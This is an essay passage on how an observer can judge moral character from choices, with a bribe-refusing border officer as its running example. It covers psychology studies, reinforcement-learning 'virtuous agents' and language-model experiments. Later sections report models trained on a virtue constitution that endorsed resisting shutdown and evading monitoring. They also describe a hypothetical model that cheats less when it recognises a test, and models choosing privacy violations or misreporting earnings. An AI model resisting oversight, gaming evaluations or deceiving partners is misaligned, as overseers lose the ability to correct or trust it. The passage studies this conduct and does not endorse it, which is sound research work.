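Asking for reasons is useful outside games too, although people often describe themselves too favourably. The HEXACO personality questionnaire, which measures honesty-humility among other traits, includes a version of Glaucon's test, in which people say whether they would steal a million dollars if they knew they could never get caught. This would work well if everyone answered truthfully, but people who would steal have a strong reason to say no.

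Sun and Schwitzgebel describe a study in which people who completed this questionnaire for a job application rated themselves much fairer than people who completed it for research. The difference was 0.86 standard deviations, so if the scores followed a bell curve, the average applicant would look fairer than about 80% of the research group. In another study, prisoners rated themselves as more moral, kind, honest and trustworthy than the average member of the community. They rated themselves higher on every good quality except obeying the law.

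However, people don't always flatter themselves. In a public-goods game, each player decides how much money to put into a shared pot that benefits the whole group. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* reports that when 568 players were asked which of four motives described them best, 54% chose selfishness and only 28% chose fairness. An admission of selfishness is more believable than a claim to be fair, because players gain nothing by making themselves look worse. If X says "I only refuse because of the inspector", the observer should usually take this more seriously than a claim to be refusing out of justice.

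Incentives can also change the reasons people give. In a dissertation on games, Iten found that rewarding players for a voluntary good deed affected how they explained it. So the observer should ask X about bribes that earned no bonus as well as those that did.

A stated reason is most useful for making predictions. Suppose X says that bribes are unfair to everyone else in the queue. If this is X's real reason, X should also refuse to let a friend jump the queue when no money changes hands. X should keep refusing bribes after the inspector leaves, but might happily accept a gift from a traveller who has already been admitted and wants nothing in return. An officer who only feared prison would have no reason to make these distinctions. Each correct prediction makes X's explanation more credible, especially if X didn't know anyone was checking.

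Feelings can distinguish people who act identically. Alzola compares two men who both continued to the maximum shock in Milgram's experiments. One was a confident businessman who was twitching and stuttering within 20 minutes. He pushed his fist into his forehead and muttered that they should stop, but he kept obeying. The other, whom Milgram calls Bruno Batta, was polite to the experimenter and completely indifferent to the man he was shocking, whom he blamed for being stubborn. Alzola suggests that the businessman may have had a weak will, while Batta saw nothing wrong with what he was doing.

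The difference matters, even though it didn't help the man receiving the shocks. But the businessman's distress is easy to misread, as is X's at turning money away. The businessman may only have been afraid of the experimenter. Feeling good about a choice is no more reliable as evidence of character, since Batson's coin-flippers were fairly pleased with themselves after cheating.

Hesitation is also hard to interpret. *It's a Terrible Choice to Make but Also a Necessary One* (Wright and Denisova, 2024) reviews research in which players hesitated before immoral acts in games. This could mean that the acts conflicted with the players' own morals, but Wright and Denisova caution that what players do in a game doesn't always directly reflect those morals. They also cite studies of the game *Detroit: Become Human* in which players largely kept to their moral codes despite having little time to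 choose. A quick answer can therefore come from settled conviction as well as from thoughtlessness.

X may pause to consider the bribe or to read a smudged passport. The observer can learn more by changing one condition at a time and timing X's refusals. If X takes longer to refuse when the bribe is larger, X is probably tempted by the money. If X takes longer only when the inspector is away, X was probably relying on the inspector's presence to make refusing easy. An officer who refuses just as quickly in every case may be indifferent to both the money and the inspector, or may have refused so many bribes that refusing has become a habit.

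### The price nobody has offered

Suppose X passes all these tests. X refuses bribes even when no inspector is watching, no bonus is at stake and nobody will gossip about it, gives a reason that predicts what X does next, and never seems tempted. X may care about justice enough to refuse any sum. Or X may be willing to sell an entry permit for $100,000, but no traveller has ever offered more than $5,000. As long as the offers stay below X's price, X will make the same choices either way.

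They could even feel the same to X. Someone who has never had a tempting offer may sincerely believe they would refuse any amount, which is close to what Kant feared.

Having a breaking point doesn't always count against someone. If an officer would take a bribe only to save a kidnapped child, most people would still call him honest. Glaucon's just man stays just under torture, but few of us would call someone unjust for failing to match him. What the breaking point is matters more, and an officer who would take a bribe for a bigger house is different from one who would take it only to save a child's life.

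The observer could keep raising the bribe, but this might corrupt an officer who would otherwise have stayed honest throughout their career. Even if X also turned down $100,000, X might accept $200,000.

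## Judging artificial agents by their choices

An artificial officer avoids this problem. Researchers could offer a copy of it $100,000, then $200,000, and if the copy gave in, they could delete it and keep the original. They could also show a thousand copies the same traveller, changing one detail each time, and no copy would remember the other tests.

It is much easier to collect choices from artificial agents than from people. But researchers also train these agents, and an agent trained to refuse bribes may have learned nothing else about honesty.

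### A trained pull towards honesty

An artificial virtuous agent is a machine designed to act from something that plays the role of a virtue. Vishwanath and colleagues propose making one by having it play their simplified border-post game. The agent's state is its location, and its eight actions include admitting or turning away a traveller and the choices about bribes, food and heating.

The agent would learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards and gradually changes how often it picks each action. If the only reward were money, it would learn to take bribes whenever they paid. So Vishwanath and colleagues add a term that pulls the agent towards a mix of actions chosen by the designer:

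$$J = \mathbb{E}[R(s,a)] - \lambda L, \qquad L = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(p_j - \pi_0(a_j)\right)^2$$

Training maximizes *J*. *R* is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and *M* is the number of actions. The agent picks action *j* with probability $p_j$, while the designer wants that probability to be $\pi_0(a_j)$. The penalty *L* grows with the difference between the two, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The method can also be used outside morality. Vishwanath and colleagues describe a delivery van in Manhattan that prefers right turns because they may be safer.

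In their main example, the designer's mix favours honesty 95% of the time and loyalty 5% of the time. They write that an agent choosing in these proportions "can be classified as honest", compared with one that learned to act more loyally.

Loyalty in this game can mean taking bribes for the family's sake, so suppose the agent faces only that choice and the designer wants it to refuse 95% of bribes. If accepting a bribe brings *g* more reward than refusing it, *J* is largest when the agent refuses with probability:

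$$q = 0.95 - \frac{g}{2\lambda}$$

If this is below zero, the agent never refuses.

| Strength of the pull (λ) | Refuses when *g* = 1 | Refuses when *g* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 0% |
| 10 | 90% | 45% |
| 100 | 94.5% | 90% |

A large enough bribe would change the agent's choice. If the designer makes the bribe ten times as valuable, the pull toward duty has to be ten times as strong for the agent to choose the same way. This kind of training consists of weighing such temptations against duty, which McDowell thinks a virtuous person doesn't do at all.

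Even an extremely strong pull would only bring the agent's refusal rate to 95%, and the penalty would then discourage it from refusing more often. An officer who rolled a twenty-sided die for each traveller, and took the bribe whenever it landed on one, would match the target perfectly. About 36% of such officers would refuse twenty bribes in a row, as X did, but few of us would call them honest if we knew about the die.

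Vishwanath and colleagues recognise that virtue depends on circumstances, and suggest letting the target vary with the state. The agent might consider bravery half the time when a relative is sick, and more often when a relative is dying. This is closer to practical wisdom, but the designer has to supply that wisdom by deciding the right target for each state.

### When the target is also the test

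If a designer trains an agent to refuse 95% of bribes and it does, the designer has learned that the training worked. The result is weak evidence of honesty, because the refusal rate is both the training target and the measure of the virtue. A comparative claim is safer, since an agent that refuses 95% of bribes is at least more honest about bribes than one that refuses half.

To find out whether the agent has learned anything broader, an observer needs to test it in a kind of situation absent from its training. A human officer could pad an overtime claim or hide a mistake from the inspector. The simplified game offers neither option, so an observer can't tell from the agent's choices there whether it is honest in general or just has a habit of picking "Reject Bribe".

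Two members of the team tried the method in 2024, in an environment based on *Papers, Please*. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) report in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* that the agents chose the honest action more often as the pull grew stronger, and came close to the target when the pull was very strong. This held in versions of the game with different chances of arrest. But they call the setting highly simplified and note that the results were sensitive to the combination of the target and the strength of the pull.

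Researchers could run a better test by reversing the agent's incentives or replacing its partners after training, then measuring how much of the disposition survives. This is like sending the inspector away from X's post, except that the researchers would also have to stop the agent from learning during the test, because otherwise they would be training it for the new conditions.

Some evidence suggests that trained moral preferences transfer poorly. *Learning Morality from Games*, a thesis from the University of Gothenburg, describes agents trained on text versions of scenes from *Detroit: Become Human*. The trained agents had clearer and more consistent preferences than an untrained version, but these preferences transferred only to a limited extent when the same sort of action was worded differently. If changing "calm the hostage" to "reassure the girl" changes an agent's choice, the agent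 probably learned something about the wording of the action.

### Six traits in a board game

In *Fog of Love*, Vishwanath and Omlin (2026) moved to a richer game, based on a board game about two people in a relationship. Each player has running scores for six traits: discipline, curiosity, extraversion, sensitivity, gentleness and sincerity. Each also has secret goals for some of these scores. In each of 100 scenes, both players simultaneously pick one of three options, which raise or lower their scores. Both players also need 30 points of satisfaction with the relationship. They usually gain points by picking the same option and lose them by picking different ones.

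Without any added pull, agents met the goal for a trait about half the time. With a pull towards one trait, they met its goal in 98% or 99% of games. Agents with a pull towards all six traits met 86% of their goals in one set-up and 98% in another. The game generates its scenes at random, so the agents couldn't have memorised them. These results are good evidence of stability, but all the tests took place in the same game.

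An agent succeeds by finishing with the assigned total, much as in *Ultima IV*, so it could choose many harsh options and still end up with enough points for gentleness. The goal can also be negative. An agent assigned a gentleness of −3 is trained towards harsh options and succeeds by choosing them. The 98% for gentleness therefore measures how reliably agents reached an assigned total, whether or not that required them to be gentle.

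Vishwanath and Omlin also trained agents to care about the relationship. This raised the share that reached 30 points of satisfaction from 8% to 95%, but they had to make the pull toward this trait 200 times as strong as for the other traits. The agents' average reward fell from about 30 to −8. Vishwanath and Omlin interpret this as a preference for agreeing with the partner over earning reward.

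But in another of their experiments, they made both agents prefer whichever option came first. These agents met 68% of all their goals, compared with 65% for the cooperative agents, because they kept picking the same option, even though neither considered what the other wanted.

### Courage, generosity and honesty in BridgeWorld

Jakob Stenseke, a philosopher at Lund University, took a different approach and let the agents' traits develop through experience. *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (Stenseke, 2022) describes a simulated world called BridgeWorld. In a tragedy of the commons, everyone pursues their own interest and everyone ends up worse off. In BridgeWorld, 100 agents live on a central island and cross bridges to four other islands to find food. They may starve, or fall into the water and drown. They can ask each other where the food is, beg for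 food and call for help.

Each agent has three numbers between −1 and +1, for courage, generosity and honesty. An agent with positive honesty tells others where the food is if it knows, and one with negative honesty lies. An agent with positive generosity shares food. An agent attempts a rescue if its courage is greater than the strength of the current, which varies at random over the same range.

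An observer could estimate an agent's courage from its choices. If it jumps in when the current is 0.3 but not when it is 0.6, its courage lies between those values. Honesty is harder to measure, because an agent with an honesty of 0.1 gives the same answers as one with 0.9. The first agent is much closer to becoming a liar, since a little more learning could push its honesty below zero. An observer who saw only their answers couldn't tell which agent better meets Aristotle's third condition, that the act proceeds from a firm character.

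After each response, the agent's traits changed according to whether it gained what it sought. Stenseke calls this gain eudaimonia, Aristotle's word for flourishing. Some agents sought only their own safety and food. Others sought praise and tried to avoid blame, and a third group had both selfish and selfless aims. In some runs, agents could also copy the traits of a more successful agent with the same aims.

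| What the agents sought | Death rate | Death rate when copying role models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no learning) | 2.45 | Not tested |
| Their own interest | 3.04 | 4.08 |
| Praise | 2.22 | 2.29 |
| Their own and others' interests | 1.84 | 1.80 |

The mixed group did best. Copying role models made things worse for the selfish agents, presumably because the most successful among them were also the most selfish.

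The agents that sought praise did only slightly better than those that learned nothing. Stenseke explains that praise encouraged reckless rescues and too much giving. An observer who counted brave and generous acts might still rate these agents highest. They also resemble the officer who refuses bribes to keep a good name. But learning from praise doesn't rule out virtue, since praise is one of the ways parents teach children to be honest.

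Stenseke acknowledges that each situation in BridgeWorld calls on only one trait, so virtues never conflict. An agent never has to decide, for example, whether to tell a truth that would send someone into a dangerous current. The death rate also leaves out things that matter morally, such as justice and respect.

### Whether a machine can have a virtue

Many philosophers would say none of these agents could have a virtue, however well it did in tests. The researchers who build them usually work with a more modest idea of virtue. Vishwanath and Omlin rely on what Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen call functional morality, in which a machine acts with some autonomy and is sensitive to moral features of its situation, without being a moral agent in the full human sense. Vishwanath and colleagues say that an agent playing the border-post game doesn't understand immigration, family or compassion,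 and doesn't need to.

The best argument for this view starts from Aristotle's claim that virtues enable something to perform its function well. Stenseke points out that a self-driving truck and a childcare robot have different functions, so they need different virtues. Designers can ask which traits make a machine good at its work without deciding whether it has feelings. Vishwanath and colleagues suggest that perseverance in a machine might concern how much to compute.

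Vishwanath and Omlin also appeal to the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who holds that virtues belong to social practices. Strategic imagination, for example, is a virtue of chess. They argue that the traits in *Fog of Love* are virtues of this kind. But on their account of MacIntyre, people must also reflect on whether a practice lets them fulfil their virtues. Vishwanath and Omlin admit that current AI can't do this and leave the reflection to the engineers, so the machine has at most part of what MacIntyre requires.

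On the opposing view, a virtue requires understanding, feeling or choosing an act for its own sake. For X, Aristotle's first condition, knowing what one is doing, was the easiest to establish. The border-post agent fails it, because the program represents "Reject Bribe" only as a number. If the designer swapped the names of two actions but left the rewards and the target mix attached to the same numbers, the agent would learn the same behaviour.

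Feeling matters more for some virtues than for others. Vishwanath and colleagues accept that bravery and temperance may be exclusively human, since they can't imagine a present-day machine feeling fear or anger. Justice may be a more plausible virtue for a machine, because treating like cases alike doesn't obviously require an emotion. But Aristotle also expects a just person to wish for what is just.

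It is harder to say whether a machine could choose honesty for its own sake. Someone might object that the agent acts honestly only because training rewarded it. Stenseke replies to a similar objection that outcomes guide the learning, but the agent's character produces the act. This seems right, since a person's upbringing can also depend on rewards. But it shows only that a trained disposition could be a virtue, since the selfish agents in BridgeWorld acquired their dispositions in the same way.

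Stenseke has since become more doubtful about building machines on moral theories. *The Use and Abuse of Normative Ethics for Moral Machines* (Stenseke, 2023) argues that machines lack the moral resources that make such theories useful to people, and will for the foreseeable future. Stenseke's doctoral thesis, *How to build nice robots* (2025), which includes the work on virtue, recommends starting from the human practices in which a machine will operate.

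The two sides could agree about everything an agent will do in the game and still disagree about whether to call it honest. The word matters because people who hear that an agent is honest will expect it to be honest elsewhere, and a disposition that the agent's designers defined for one task gives them no reason to expect this.

### Training a language model to be virtuous

Language models make the argument about understanding harder to settle, because they can explain what a bribe is and whom it wrongs. Anthropic also uses the language of virtue in its 2026 constitution for its Claude models, which states the aim that Claude should be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent".

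In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) tested the effects of training models on three constitutions they had written. The first described an Aristotelian virtuous agent that pursues excellence with honesty, temperance and justice, and values its autonomy and dignity. The second described a subordinate agent that lets humans set its goals. The third listed general principles for being helpful and harmless. A model criticised and revised answers in light of each constitution, and the revised answers became the training data.

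One of the training prompts asks how to steal a grandfather's wallet. All three constitutions would lead a model to refuse, so you can't tell from a refusal which one it learned. Del Pinal and colleagues therefore also asked questions such as whether the model would let a human overseer shut it down without justification. Questions like this were a new kind of situation for the versions trained only on ordinary safety prompts, but other versions were trained on them directly.

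The more training in virtue models received, the more they endorsed and displayed behaviour that would be dangerous in a very powerful AI, such as seeking resources or freedom from monitoring. But the virtuous models were especially good at refusing to help with weapons, crime and misinformation. The subordinate models were the least likely to show the dangerous behaviour but the easiest to misuse.

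This suggests that training in virtue can affect conduct well beyond refusing to help with a theft. But the constitution praised autonomy and self-worth, so it is not very surprising that the models became less willing to accept control. A constitution that put more weight on humility might have had a different effect. It is also debatable whether resisting an unjustified shutdown is a fault. Del Pinal and colleagues measured how dangerous the behaviour would be, but to judge character, an observer would also have to decide what a virtuous AI should do.

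They also tested both what models said and what they did, by asking models whether they would make certain statements and separately placing them in realistic tasks where they could act accordingly. An observer needs both kinds of test because a model could say that cheating is wrong and still cheat. Seror's test, in which models rated moral statements, could not have revealed such a mismatch.

### Keeping promises when it costs money

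Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, studied conduct more directly by giving nine language models a series of business decisions. In one scenario, the model plays the head of a technology company and must decide each month whether to use data that violates people's privacy. If only one of two competitors uses such data, that company wins 75% of the new users. In the other scenarios, the model can misreport its earnings to a business partner or save money by polluting.

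Each scenario came in two forms, a public-goods game and a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by acting badly whatever the other does, but both do worse if both act badly than if both act well. Backmann and colleagues also varied whether the other player always cooperated or never did, and whether a low payoff could end the game early. They didn't tell the models to maximise profit.

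The share of moral choices ranged from 7.9% for Qwen-3-235B-A22B to 76.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Newer models have since replaced all nine models tested, so these figures are not a guide to current systems. But the experiment shows how much a verdict on a model can depend on the circumstances in which it is observed.

GPT-4o cooperated 20% of the time when the game had no moral story and 68% when it had one. Every model behaved less morally when a low payoff could end the game, and less morally in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public-goods game. Part of the gap between the two games came from the scoring, because a player can contribute half in a public-goods game but must either cooperate or defect in a prisoner's dilemma. When Backmann and colleagues counted only full contributions as moral, GPT-4o's score in the public-goods game fell markedly.

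Models generally behaved best when they had signed a contract with a partner, and worst when users' privacy was at stake. The other player's conduct also affected their choices, especially those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An observer should score retaliation differently in the contract and privacy cases. It may be fair to stop sharing profits with a partner who keeps cheating, but a competitor's misuse of private data doesn't justify misusing more of it, since the users have done nothing wrong.

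The game, story, opponent and risk of elimination together predicted 87% of the variation in DeepSeek-R1's scores but only 26% of the variation in Llama-3.3-70B's. Backmann and colleagues suggest that a less predictable model may be riskier. But DeepSeek-R1 was the more predictable of the two and still made the moral choice only 15% of the time.

Changing the wording mattered much less than changing the situation. Backmann and colleagues paraphrased two of the set-ups in three ways each and tested them on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The models' moral scores differed from those on the originals by an average of 1.8 percentage points. In tests by Wasson and colleagues, however, swapping the order of two wrongs usually changed how a model ranked them. A model may be sensitive to only some kinds of rewording, so an observer should try several.

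The assigned role also makes a model's choices harder to interpret. A model that violates privacy as John may be imitating a ruthless executive. To check, an observer could give the model the same decision in the role of a nurse, in the role of a judge and with no role. If its choices change, the observer has learned more about how the model plays those roles than about a trait that lasts across them. This still matters to anyone who plans to use the model in one of those roles.

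### What a cheating rate shows

An observer could also count how often a model cheats. Suppose testers give two models tasks in 25 scenarios, with the same number of runs in each, and both models cheat in 4% of runs. That rate would help someone deciding whether to use either model for similar work, but it is weaker evidence of whether either model is honest. One model might cheat in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24, while the other cheats in 4% of the runs of each scenario. Users could avoid the scenario where the first model cheats, but the second might cheat in any of them. An observer would need the results for each scenario to tell the two models apart.

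Avoiding cheating is also only one part of honesty. A model could avoid cheating and still mislead people about how confident it is, or fail to mention a mistake. When a model does cheat, it may have misunderstood the rules, which is a different fault from knowingly breaking them. Even a cheating rate of zero would not rule out rare lapses, as with X's refusals.

A low rate of cheating in tests is weaker evidence of virtue if the model can recognise a test. Suppose it cheats in 1% of the runs it classifies as tests and 20% of those it classifies as real work. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, it will cheat in 2.9% of tests. If it always recognises real work, it will cheat in 20% of real work. Running more tests of the same kind would make the testers more certain of the 2.9% figure without revealing the 20%. They would have to make the tests harder to distinguish from real work, or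 check real work as well.

Testers can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, which may mention that the task looks like a test or explain why the model broke a rule. But written reasoning can be an incomplete record of how a model decides, so testers who find no mention of a test can't conclude that the model took the task for real work.

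## Reaching a verdict and stating its limits

An observer with a long and varied record of X's choices can still misjudge X, because people make predictable mistakes when they infer character from conduct. These mistakes can make X look better or worse than the record justifies.

### Reading character into forced conduct

People tend to explain an act by the agent's character or opinions even when they know that circumstances forced it. Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, asked 51 students at Duke University to read a short essay about Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly another student's exam answer, and estimate the writer's true opinion. Some participants learned that the writer had been free to choose a side, and others that the exam question had assigned one. The table shows their average estimates, on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for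 him).

| | Pro-Castro essay | Anti-Castro essay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| The exam question set the side | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |

Knowing that an essay was assigned only halved the difference. The second row would show no difference if participants had thought that an assigned essay revealed nothing about its writer.

Jones and Harris wondered whether some participants had overlooked the instruction, so they repeated the experiment with a debating speech whose side a team adviser had assigned. Participants rated the debater's freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom, yet their estimates for the two speeches still differed by almost 18 points. Making participants write a speech for an assigned side themselves made no systematic difference. A third experiment used recorded speeches about racial segregation, and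 participants again inferred the speakers' opinions from assigned speeches, even though the speakers had a list of ready-made arguments.

A judge who knows that an inspector was standing behind X may similarly give X too much credit for refusing a bribe. But it isn't always a mistake to learn something from conduct under pressure. Jennings (2010), in *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions*, uses Bayes' rule to work out when it is reasonable:

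$$P(A \mid E, C) = P(A)\cdot\frac{P(C \mid A)}{P(C)}\cdot\frac{P(E \mid A, C)}{P(E \mid C)}$$

*A* means that X is honest, *E* that X refused the bribe, and *C* that the inspector was watching. The refusal doesn't change the probability that X is honest if the inspector watches honest officers as often as others, and if the others refuse as often as honest officers do when he is watching. If a few reckless officers take bribes in front of him, a refusal is slight evidence of honesty.

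Suppose again that 10% of officers are honest and refuse 98% of bribes, while the rest refuse 70% when alone but 90% when the inspector is watching. Ten refusals in front of the inspector raise the probability that X is honest to 21%. A judge who forgot about the inspector would put it at 76%.

Jennings found that the estimates of 127 students fitted a model of this kind, assuming the students thought the pressure on the writer was strong but not irresistible. This is weak evidence that they reasoned well, because Jennings chose the strength of pressure that fitted best. Jennings also thinks the estimates were probably wrong. When people judge essays that other participants wrote under instruction, their estimates are closer to the views in the essays than to the writers' stated beliefs. An observer should therefore estimate how many officers would refuse in the same circumstances before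 looking at what X did.

### Why bad acts count for more

In 1979, the psychologists Reeder and Brewer proposed a theory of when people infer a trait from a single act. As *Evolutionary Influences on Attribution and Affect* (2017) explains, the theory predicts that people will confidently call someone dishonest after one dishonest act, but will not call someone honest after one honest act. Honest acts can have many other causes, such as a good mood or the hope of a benefit. For ability, the theory predicts that people will infer more from a success than from a failure. Anyone who slam-dunks a basketball must be able to do it, but even Michael Jordan missed sometimes, so a miss is only weak evidence that a player can't.

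It can be reasonable to give bad acts more weight than good ones, because a dishonest act can be much stronger evidence than an honest one. With the figures above, one bribe taken when nobody is watching offsets the evidence from about eight refusals.

It is a mistake to give every bad act this weight. According to the theory, people consider the circumstances of an honest act but largely ignore those of a dishonest one. Bauman and Helzer also write in *Interpersonal Consequences of Moral Judgments about Others* that people are especially prone to blame moral transgressions on defects of character. Suppose that 30% of honest officers and 60% of the others would take a bribe to buy medicine for a feverish child. Taking the bribe only doubles the odds that an officer isn't honest, and about two ordinary refusals would cancel that out.

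The theory also has limits. It treats friendliness and charity differently from honesty, so one unkind act shouldn't lead people to call someone unkind. *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* reports the opposite asymmetry for moderate traits and behaviour. People also revise harsh judgements. Kim, Theriault and colleagues (2022) found a bias towards positive revisions when new information reframed an earlier act, partly because the information pointed to outside causes. If a judge learns that a smuggler was holding X's child hostage, the judge may view X's acceptance of an envelope much less harshly.

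### Seeing a change too soon

The psychologists Nadav Klein and Ed O'Brien studied how much evidence people need to decide that someone's character has changed. Chicago Booth's *The moral tipping point* describes one of their experiments, about an office worker called Barbara who sometimes held doors and paid compliments, and at other times jumped queues and gossiped. Participants imagined that her behaviour improved or got worse, and judged how many weeks the change had to last before she had become a different sort of person. They decided she had changed for the worse after a few bad acts, but needed many good ones to decide she had changed for the better.

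*People use less information than they think to make up their minds* reports seven studies with more than 2,000 participants. In a typical one, some people looked at evidence piece by piece and stopped when they had made up their minds, while others saw a sample and predicted how many pieces they would need. The predictions were higher than the number of pieces people actually used. An observer who promises to keep an open mind about X for a hundred decisions may therefore reach a verdict much earlier, and should fix in advance how many decisions to review.

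It sometimes makes sense to demand more evidence that someone has improved than that they have declined. A corrupt officer has good reason to fake reform before a promotion, but hardly anyone benefits from pretending to become corrupt. This concern is a poor reason to doubt Barbara, because she gains little by holding a door.

### Checking one judge against others

An observer can give the same file to several judges, who should write down their verdicts before discussing them, because five judges who have already talked may provide little more evidence than one. *Moral conformity in a digital world* describes an experiment in which people judged moral dilemmas either privately or in a group of actors working for the researchers. People's judgements of what was permissible shifted towards the actors' judgements when they were in the group.

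Even independent judges can seem to agree more than they do. Suppose two judges each call 90% of X's decisions honest. If they picked those decisions at random, they would still agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

If the judges agree about 86% of the decisions, kappa is only 0.22, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

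Judges can also agree because they share a bias. To test for the one that Jones and Harris found, the observer could remove every mention of the inspector from half the files. If both groups of judges rate X equally honest, those who read about the inspector are ignoring that information. The observer should also ask the judges beforehand what they would do in X's place. In one group of the debate experiment, participants who were more favourable to Castro thought the debater was too. The correlation was .93, though the group had only seven people.

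### Asking X and the people who know X

Judges who have only a file miss what X's friends and relatives have seen. In *Agreement on the perception of moral character*, a study by Helzer, Furr and colleagues, 173 people rated their own character, and 493 friends, relatives and other acquaintances rated them too. The questionnaire had 41 statements, such as "Tells the truth" and "Rarely overindulges".

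People's ratings of their own overall moral character correlated at .36 with an acquaintance's rating, and two acquaintances' ratings of the same person correlated at .24. Acquaintances agreed most about temperance, at .35, and least about honesty, at .09. Their agreement about overall character was .36 for people from the local community but only .08 for students.

The low figure for honesty is a problem for anyone judging X by reputation. By the Spearman-Brown formula, an observer would need ratings from 13 acquaintances per person for the average rating of overall character to correlate at .8 with the average from another 13. For honesty, the observer would need 41. Sun and Schwitzgebel suggest that honesty is hard to judge because, to catch someone lying, you have to know the truth and also notice that the person is misrepresenting it.

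Helzer and colleagues think the agreement they found is evidence that moral character exists. Allowing for how much acquaintances liked the person barely changed the results, which suggests they didn't agree only because they liked the person equally. Helzer and colleagues also argue that acquaintances weren't just repeating what people say about themselves, because agreement would then have been strongest for the most desirable qualities, and it was weaker for those. This argument is fair for the study as a whole, but X's colleagues may never have seen X refuse a bribe, so the observer should ask each of them what they saw and what they only heard.

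Pringle, Sun and Carlson, in *What is the moral person like?*, used two samples totaling 458 participants to separate what people and their acquaintances agree on from what only one side sees. Kara-Yakoubian (2024), in *Moral character is shaped by self-view, reputation, and shared perceptions*, reports that in the first sample, the shared view accounted for less than a fifth of the impressions, while people's distinctive views of themselves accounted for about a quarter. A general tendency to be positive also played a large part. Still, in the second sample, people whom both sides saw as more moral were more likely to give generously in a game with real choices about money.

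Self-reports and acquaintances' reports both have biases. People can overlook their own faults to protect their self-esteem, and their friends can be just as generous, which Sun and Schwitzgebel call a "pal-serving" bias. They note that acquaintances' reports tend to be even more favourable than self-reports. People also tend to nominate informants who think well of them. The ideal informant would know X well without particularly liking X, but people who know someone well usually like them.

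Sun and Schwitzgebel warn that self-ratings can rank people in reverse order of virtue. If everyone exaggerated equally, the order would still be right, but a scrupulous officer may remember every misleading remark they have made and give themselves a 6 out of 10, while a careless one who has never thought about such remarks claims a 9. The careless officer's friends may have equally low standards. *Being good to look good* found that people who reported a strong moral character were more likely to say they would behave morally, but that some of them adjusted their standards to protect their reputations and judged others more harshly than themselves.

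The observer can reduce these biases by asking the same kinds of people, such as one friend, one partner and one colleague, about every officer. If X's partner and X's colleague disagree, they may both be right, because X may behave differently with each of them.

### Choosing the words

A verdict can claim more or less, and a stronger claim needs more evidence.

| Verdict | What the observer needs |
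|---|---|
| X refused 20 bribes in March | An accurate log |
| X refuses bribes more often than most officers | Other officers' responses to similar offers |
| X is honest enough about bribes to work unsupervised | A stated threshold and enough cases to show that X meets it |
| X is honest | Evidence from varied settings, and about X's reasons |
| X is a good person | Evidence about every major virtue, and a way to weigh them |

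The second verdict is comparative, so it could be true of a corrupt officer. At a post where most officers accept half the bribes they are offered, an officer who accepts a fifth is more honest than most. Ratings by acquaintances have the same weakness, because researchers use them mainly to compare people.

An absolute verdict needs a standard, and no one would meet a standard of perfection. The philosopher Christine Swanton treats virtue as a threshold concept, so a disposition can be a virtue if it responds well enough to what matters, even when a better response is possible. Daniel Russell similarly argues that someone can fall short of the ideal and still be virtuous enough to count as virtuous. On either view, X could be honest and still have room to improve. But neither philosopher specifies the threshold as a number of bribes, so the observer has to choose a threshold and defend it.

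Thresholds can also hide differences between people. O'Brien (2022) suggests that they lead people to ask whether someone did what they were supposed to do, instead of how much they improved. An officer who has cut their rate of taking bribes from 30% to 5% may get no credit. Ratings can also hide differences among people above the threshold. In a study by Klein and Epley, described in *The preference for potential in competence, not in morality*, people thought a professor who gave away $10,000 of an $80,000 grant was just as nice as one who gave away all of it. They did distinguish between wrongs, and thought worse of someone for keeping a whole bag of lost money than for keeping part of it. It is therefore better to state X's record as well as whether X passes.

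A verdict on one virtue is also safer than one on overall character, given Vranas's doubts about whether most people are good, bad or anything in between. Sun and Schwitzgebel point out that a narrow verdict is often more useful too. Someone hiring a nurse mainly wants to know whether the nurse will be compassionate towards patients. For the same reason, the verdict on X should name the settings and dates it covers. A verdict on an artificial officer should also name the version, because an update can suddenly change its conduct.

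### One grave lapse in a good record

Suppose X refuses 300 bribes over ten years and then sells an entry permit to a human trafficker. It would be absurd to call X "99.7% honest" for accepting only one offer in 301, because the percentage would be the same if X had pocketed a $5 tip instead of selling the permit.

The observer first has to find out whether this was a single lapse. Suppose the post discovers one in ten of the bribes officers take. If X took only one, the post had a 10% chance of discovering it. If X took ten, it had a 39% chance of discovering exactly one. One discovery is therefore almost four times as likely if X took ten bribes as if X took one.

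One crime can also involve many choices. To sell the permit, X may have had to negotiate a price, forge a signature, hide the money and lie to the inspector for weeks. X had a chance to stop at each step, so such a fraud is much stronger evidence against X's honesty than a bribe taken in panic and reported the next morning. The observer should stop calling X honest after the planned fraud, but "honest, with one serious lapse under pressure" may be accurate after the panicked bribe. In both cases, the verdict should mention the 300 refusals and the crime separately, because an average would hide both.

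### An agent that has changed

If an agent has changed, the observer should divide the record at the time of the change. Suppose an officer took 30 of the 100 bribes offered before a reprimand in June and has refused all 40 offered since. Overall, the officer took 21% of the bribes, but this figure describes neither period. If the officer were still taking 30%, the chance of 40 refusals in a row would be less than one in a million, so the officer's conduct has almost certainly changed.

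The officer's conduct has improved since June, but it is less clear that their character has. The reprimand may have taught the officer why bribes are unfair, or only made them afraid of another reprimand. The observer would have to test again whether the officer is acting out of fear or concern for reputation, since the results from before June are out of date. Meanwhile, the observer can say that the officer "has refused every bribe since June", which acknowledges the improvement without claiming to know its cause.

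The date of the change should come from an event such as the reprimand. An observer who instead divides the log at the most flattering point can make almost anyone look reformed, because even a corrupt officer's log usually has a point after which the few remaining choices are all refusals.

### How much proof a decision needs

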